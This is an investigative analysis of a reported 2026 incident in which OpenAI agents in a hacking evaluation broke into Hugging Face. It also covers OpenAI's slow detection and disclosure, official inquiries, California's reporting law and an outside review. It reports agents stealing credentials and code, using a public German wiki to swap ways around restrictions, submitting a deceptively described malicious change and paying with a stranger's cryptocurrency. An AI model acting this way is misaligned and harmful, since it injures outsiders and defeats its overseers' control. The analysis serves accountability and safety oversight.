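OpenAI has conceded most of what critics said about its monitoring, but it has not explained why it didn't say in its first public statement when it had noticed the agents. Officials began asking the same questions in August. Two states have since subpoenaed the company, and members of Congress from both parties have demanded documents. The California office that receives AI incident reports said the state's reporting law did not apply.

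### Was anyone watching the test?

Marley Smith, an intelligence specialist at the non-profit World Ethical Data Foundation, thought OpenAI had either left the agent unattended and not realised what it was doing, or had known and been unable to contain it. Smith told Reuters that both possibilities were "dangerous and alarming", according to CTech's version of the story.

For July, the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring support the first explanation. Neither explanation fits June 27, when responders knew about the network scan but advised that the run could continue.

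In July, Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, saw a hint of the problem in a new OpenAI announcement. The company said it was monitoring agents' full sequences of actions instead of judging each step separately. Casper told Scientific American that OpenAI had apparently not done this before, and that it should be standard. His inference was reasonable, but the announcement was about models on long tasks in general and did not show what monitoring OpenAI used on its hacking tests.

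Joshua Saxe defended the testing as normal but told the magazine that OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap it, or cut it off completely from outside networks. An air gap would have protected Hugging Face even if nobody was monitoring the agents, but OpenAI would have needed another way to supply their software packages. Saxe acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

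OpenAI first responded to Reuters' story by saying it contained inaccuracies, which it did not specify. On August 26, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and admitted that its monitors had not run on these evaluations, in effect accepting Smith's first explanation.

### Is reading the logs elementary?

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini in August that AI companies could analyse their agents' logs to see what the agents had been doing. He called this "101 of agent monitoring" and said he was not really sure why the leading companies don't do it.

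Delangue is right that OpenAI did not need to invent anything to detect the break-in, because it already had software that read agents' reasoning. But detecting a break-in during a hacking test is harder than he makes it sound, and his own company's first alert during the attack apparently did not page anyone.

OpenAI has since conceded the point in practice by requiring this monitoring when it tests its most capable models with tools. It has done less about Delangue's requests for information. On July 25 he called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence. He also asked for the agents' traces, the detailed records of what they did, with sensitive parts removed.

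John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, also asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know how the agent had rationalised its behaviour, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026).

On August 26, OpenAI published short excerpts of its agents' reasoning and messages. These partly answer Schulman, because some show agents doubting that the attack was allowed and then carrying on. But OpenAI chose the excerpts, and without fuller records, outsiders cannot judge how early someone reading the logs would have seen that something was wrong.

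### Will companies pay for safety on their own?

Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, told Reuters that the attack should make people ask how much AI companies will invest in safety while they compete with each other. He wants government oversight "because it won't happen otherwise".

The best evidence for his view is that OpenAI's executives put the release schedule first when employees warned them about poor monitoring. Other companies face similar pressure. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies. The institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

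Ladish's argument is about what companies do before anything goes wrong. OpenAI can point to its work on safeguards during the August pause, which it says came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but it did that work after the break-in had become public.

Government oversight would have helped only if it covered work inside the company. Forlini reported that in early August the Trump administration and the leading AI companies discussed a framework under which the companies would submit new models for review 30 days before release. OpenAI never intended to release Internal Model 1, so such a review would not have covered it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, had a more relevant proposal. She called for more visibility into how AI companies use their AI internally and how they test products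 before release.

### What did the first statement leave out?

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July 21 statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". After Reuters reported the delay, Paganini (2026) wrote in the Security Affairs post *Reuters* that OpenAI had framed its disclosure as transparency but that the actual timeline was "considerably less flattering".

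OpenAI wrote in its statement that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally", but did not say when. It acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two teams connected, so a careful reader could work out that OpenAI had been late, but not by how much.

The sentence about the discovery is also misleading. It follows a description of the break-in at Hugging Face, so "this anomalous activity" seems to mean the break-in, but the alert on July 19 was about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems.

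OpenAI had connected the two incidents only the day before its first statement, which excuses some gaps in its account of the attack but not the omission of the alert's date, since the alert was only two days old. On July 23, OpenAI president Greg Brockman avoided journalists' questions by saying the investigation was still going on. In updates on July 28 and 29, OpenAI added details about the software flaw, the accounts its agents had used and its outside advisers, but again left out the date of detection. Its full written account, which included the date, came 36 days after the first statement.

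Paganini exaggerates once, writing that OpenAI's staff were reading Hugging Face's blog to learn what their own model had been doing. No source supports this, and OpenAI says an internal alert led it to the agents.

In September, a separate incident made OpenAI's disclosures look worse. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it until after a Reuters story, when it confirmed the incident. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees, which does not rule out pressure from executives. If the employees are right, OpenAI staff had detected this incident and the company chose not to tell the public.

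### Is the alarm exaggerated?

Alan Woodward's argument that the agent had not "gone rogue" is about its motives, so it does not rebut the criticism of OpenAI's slow detection. If the agent was cheating at its assigned task, its behaviour was easier to foresee, and OpenAI had more reason to watch for it. Woodward also said that letting the agent get as far as it did was "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

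OpenAI has repeatedly called the attack "unprecedented". Its scale may have been, but staff had already seen warning signs in May and June. Hugging Face had no precedent to go by either, and it noticed the attack within days. An OpenAI employee told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", according to a letter quoted in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, from the office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal. This is only one unnamed person's view, but it fits the earlier warnings.

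OpenAI also stresses that the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data. That assurance does not address how long the company took to notice the attack, or the harm to Hugging Face, which lost credentials and source code. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky the agents had hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

### What have officials demanded?

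| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Deadline | OpenAI's known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | 15 state attorneys general | Asked OpenAI to preserve records and stop similar hacking tests | None stated | None known |
| August 10 | 29 House Democrats | Sent 23 questions | August 24 | Replied on August 31 |
| August 20 | Alabama's attorney general | Issued a subpoena with 16 requests | September 14 | None known |
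| September 9 | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican | Opened a subcommittee investigation with 16 questions | October 1 | Pointed to its published report |
| September 9 | Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | Sent a letter asking for answers and records | September 24 | None known |
| October 1 | California's attorney general | Revealed a subpoena | Not known | None known |

The 15 attorneys general, in a letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), complained that OpenAI had been "unaware" of its agent's escape during the attack. They asked OpenAI to keep all records about how it found out and not to punish whistleblowers. Much of their case came from Reuters' unnamed sources, and only one of those sources made the claim about disconnected monitoring.

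Alabama went further and issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands everything relating to OpenAI's "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion, which could bring out the responders' unpublished messages from the weekend of July 18 and 19. The subpoena is based on a consumer-protection law, and failing to notice an attack is not obviously a deceptive trade practice. What OpenAI told the public about its safety may therefore matter more to the case than the delay.

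Alabama also wants the name of every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request has no time limit. The answer could identify the people who warned executives about monitoring before the attack. It could also discourage employees from raising concerns, which would work against the whistleblower protection Alabama had requested earlier in the month.

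In a letter, the House Democrats asked when and how OpenAI had first learned of the attack, and whether Hugging Face had found it first (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

OpenAI replied by pointing to its published documents, the Black Hat talk and the outside review. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and set a new deadline of September 15. He complained that OpenAI had not released its logs, explained the reports of disconnected monitoring or counted how often its models had got online without permission. He no longer asked when OpenAI had learned of the attack, a question answered in the August 26 report.

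Casar also wrote that OpenAI had let its evaluations continue after the alerts on June 27 and July 5. This is accurate for the June alert but not for the July one, after which the tests stopped for two days.

Hawley mainly criticized what OpenAI did after noticing a problem. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called it "reckless" not to take more drastic action once researchers knew that agents had gone rogue. The clearest example is OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let the run continue. CyberScoop quoted OpenAI as responding that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, but that report gives no reasons for the decision.

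Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages that its agents posted on public websites. In the same letter, he cited researchers who suggest that OpenAI knew about the German site by June and took steps to cut off access. If they are right, OpenAI eventually noticed those messages, and the better question is why it did not disclose them.

Federal agencies have said little in public. The FBI declined to comment to Fox Business. The White House's cyber office had not answered a question from The National (2026) about whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But Casar wrote that OpenAI's reply to Congress did not name any authorities.

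California's subpoena is the latest known official step. According to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, it is part of a broader investigation into the cybersecurity risks from OpenAI's models. None of the inquiries is known to have led to a finding or penalty.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. O’Melveny, a law firm, lists four kinds of incident:

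- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

Goodwin (2025), another law firm, adds that deception counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

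At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, so deception is the only category that might have applied. The statute's exception for evaluations belongs to that category and covers evaluations designed to bring out deception. ExploitGym tests hacking, so KQED reads the exception too broadly when it writes that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Snow may still be right, because the agents rarely wrote about deceiving people and the risk of catastrophe may have been too small.

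Even when an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from "discovering" it to file a report, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting period therefore doesn't start until the company notices the incident. If the attack had qualified and the 15 days had started with the alert on July 19, OpenAI could have reported on time as late as August 3, even though it had missed the whole attack.

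The answer would be different if the agents' activity in June had qualified by itself. Counting from June 27, the 15 days would have ended on July 12, during the attack. Because the state put the attack below the threshold, it has not had to decide what counts as discovery. The deadline gives companies little incentive to look for incidents, because it only starts when they find one.

The public would not necessarily have learned anything from a report to the state either, because the emergency office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027.

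State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. The bill would have required annual outside audits, and an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover its hacking tests. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill and was running for Congress when he said this. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

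Blumenthal wrote that breaking into other companies "could be considered a federal crime". Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear, but that hacking is illegal only if done knowingly. If he is right, OpenAI's failure to notice the attack could help it in a criminal case, because its staff could not have knowingly let the attack continue.

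## How far has OpenAI's account been checked by outsiders?

Outsiders have checked much of what the agents did between July 7 and 13, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of when the company noticed the break-in or why it took so long. METR and Redwood Research did the main outside review, and their agreement with OpenAI left those questions out. Journalists and volunteers have since found more misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. Their findings show that the company took far longer to notice some other cases, but they don't change the date on which it learned about the Hugging Face attack.

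### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the review with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on July 29 and expected to spend two days at its offices. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and in their second, they noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back for two more days after each report.

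The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. Wijk and colleagues started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for ExploitGym agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 different transcripts. The reviewers also had the board's messages and files, more than 70,000 in all.

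To estimate how many transcripts were missing, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. This is a good test because if OpenAI had held back many embarrassing transcripts, many messages on the board would have had no matching agent. However, it can't detect agents that never used the main board. OpenAI also didn't copy the board until July 20, after agents had gained the access needed to alter it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had done so but could not rule it out.

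The reviewers had no access to Internal Model 1, which had driven most of the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The reviewers couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for data. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, so its mistakes could have skewed the results. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The reviewers caught this mistake but expect that they missed others.

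The review supports several of the dates used to measure the delay. Its transcripts show the agents losing access to Hugging Face on July 13, as Hugging Face had reported. The reviewers' times for the first theft of data and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers also match OpenAI's table. But the reviewers had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, so they did not confirm the table to the minute.

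### What the agreement left out

The review had to answer seven questions about the models involved, the agents' instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. None was about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded everything after July 13, including the alert and the agents' most serious intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

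The reviewers did not test OpenAI's explanation of the delay. They did not see its technical report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. A reader could easily mistake the review for an endorsement of the whole account, because the review and the report both came out on August 26 and OpenAI writes that the reviewers' work "informed its own analysis".

The reviewers already had some evidence about the missing days. OpenAI's copy of the package server has entries up to July 19, but the reviewers ended their graphs at July 13 because later activity was outside the agreed period. With a wider mandate, they could at least have measured how busy the board was while OpenAI noticed nothing.

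OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the reviewers' private report to OpenAI, and cut some details of how Internal Model 1 was trained and used. The reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

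METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The reviewers admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but stood by their conclusions. The wording is probably gentler as a result, but the counts of agents and messages would have been harder to soften.

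### CrowdStrike and the other companies

In its July 29 update, OpenAI said it had also hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and how this had affected other companies. The technical report says that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped "validate key findings", but OpenAI does not identify those findings or say what CrowdStrike concluded.

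CrowdStrike does not appear to have published anything about this work. OpenAI says it hired the firm to assist its lawyers, and companies often keep such work confidential. CrowdStrike may well have seen the logs from July 19, since its work covered OpenAI's own network. If so, it could confirm the time of the alert. OpenAI has not said that it asked the firm to examine when staff noticed the agents or why they did not notice sooner.

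Other companies have confirmed smaller parts of the account. OpenAI says it worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws in the package server, and Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its platform. Neither company could know what OpenAI's staff had seen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contained "essentially no verbatim model reasoning" and no reasoning by employees. The first complaint is slightly overstated, because OpenAI published short excerpts from its agents. The missing employee reasoning matters more for understanding the delay, because without it outsiders cannot check why responders let the ExploitGym run continue on June 27.

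### The German wiki

Agents hijacked DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter first reported this for Reuters on September 4, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. A group including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits by the agents, which had used the site to exchange answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI said the hijacking had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack.

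The wiki matters here because OpenAI's staff may have noticed the agents using it in June. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents began posting links there on May 24, made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, and stopped completely on June 22. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity ended abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

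If they are right, someone at OpenAI knew by June 22 that agents had built a message board on a public website. On June 27, responders let the ExploitGym run continue. That decision would be even harder to defend if the responders had heard about the message board.

But the evidence for June is weak. Seetharaman and Satter write that the visits came after the episode. If so, the visits would not explain why it stopped. It may have stopped because the agents' run ended. Another burst of edits came on July 1 and 2, so any block in June did not keep every agent out.

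Reuters' two inside sources said in early September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which suggests a date later than June. Both accounts could be true if a research team stopped the run in June and senior staff did not hear about it at the time, as happened with the first message board.

OpenAI's statement on X did not say when the company had learned about the wiki, though Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* treats the statement as an apparent admission that OpenAI knew well before the Reuters story. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. EU law gives providers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones, so the report's date could help establish when OpenAI found out.

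Nolan attributes to Reuters the claim that executives pressured employees to keep quiet, but that claim is not in the original Reuters story. Reuters's sources said officials had kept the incident secret, and that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Willison found a cover-up hard to believe because the evidence was on public websites. Still, the researchers did not identify the edits as the work of AI agents until late August, two months after most of the activity had ended.

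### The Hugging Face accounts hijacked in May

In mid-September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May 13. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found the activity the week before. The table compares the Reuters story, as republished by Claims Journal, with OpenAI's technical report.

| Point | OpenAI, August 26 | Reuters, September |
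|---|---|---|
| Accounts used on May 13 | One agent used one user's exposed access key | Agents compromised two users' accounts |
| What agents did on May 13 | Searched for a protein database file needed for a task | Also sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for a way in |
| Activity on May 26 | Agents found six exposed keys, then created a repository and a simple web relay on Hugging Face | Not mentioned |
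| Damage to Hugging Face | None mentioned | No evidence of a break-in |
| Link to the July attack | No evidence of one for the May 26 activity | No evidence of one, according to both OpenAI and the researchers |
| Whether staff noticed | A team saw unauthorised internet access around May 26 | OpenAI failed to detect the May 13 probing, according to Wiedermann-Möller |

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had already disclosed the May 13 event, but it had disclosed only the use of one access key to look for a file, not the second account or the probing. OpenAI had still been more open about May than the Reuters story suggests, because it had also disclosed the six keys that agents used on May 26, which the story leaves out.

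The attribution to OpenAI's agents is fairly well supported. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told Reuters that the behaviour matched theirs "to a tee", and OpenAI did not dispute it. Pusateri said the company had privately notified Hugging Face about what Wiedermann-Möller had flagged. OpenAI probably learned the full extent of the probing from Wiedermann-Möller.

This finding adds an earlier warning sign that OpenAI's staff missed. It does not change when OpenAI first knew of a problem, because there is no sign that staff noticed the activity on May 13. Wiedermann-Möller argued that catching the behaviour in May "could’ve prevented the later incident". It might have, but OpenAI continued the tests even after its staff caught agents online later that month and scanning a network in June.

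### Cases that took months to find

Volunteers kept looking, and Reuters reported that agents had used at least 10 more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described further finds, many of them not independently confirmed. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. Agents had also misused RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI employees realised their own AI was responsible only after Von Arx's group found the activity.

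In September, OpenAI started publishing its own incident reports under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six. In early October, chief executive Sam Altman promised to disclose more incidents but said that none would be as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

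*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there were 19 cases by October 16. Most of these took place in May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. The latest four happened in June, and OpenAI was unaware of three of them until August or September. In one, on June 26, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency to finish a task. OpenAI discovered this in September, at least 67 days later.

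The comparatively short delay of 8.3 days between the first theft of data from Hugging Face and the alert is probably weak evidence of how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents in July, because the agents set off that alert by attacking OpenAI itself. When agents affected only outsiders, OpenAI often had no alert and found the evidence much later, or outsiders found it first.

The later cases also show that OpenAI still had a lot to find when it gave its early assurances. On July 28 it reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed accounts on other services, and said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The claim about severity still stands, but outsiders lack access to the records they would need to check it.

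### Was the review independent?

The reviewers believe their work "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of AI misbehaviour. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the review to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs.

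Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". Some online critics argued that a review is not independent if the company under investigation can redact it, and that OpenAI got credit for openness without submitting to real scrutiny.

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, pointed to a conflict of interest. METR needs companies to keep giving it access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. He wants dozens of investigators who have no such relationship and can take as long as they need. The reviewers' footnote about their drafting decisions supports his concern.

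Wildeford's comparison goes too far, because OpenAI encrypted the main model instead of destroying it, preserved the package server's files and twice gave the reviewers more time. Despite the right to redact, the reviewers disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motives and published their discovery of falsified transcripts. The review was a good precedent for studying the behaviour of AI agents but a poor one for holding the company to account, since the agreement excluded most of what OpenAI itself had done.

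METR had asked for much more. The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, it proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations into the worst ones. The table compares the access METR considers necessary, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what the reviewers had.

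| METR's proposal | The review at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
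| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

METR's proposal is mainly about why models misbehave and whether their training caused it. To explain OpenAI's delay, an investigator would need different evidence, including every alert from July 8 to 19, the responders' messages, and interviews with the staff on call. Alabama's subpoena asks for some of this material, but the public may never see what OpenAI hands over.
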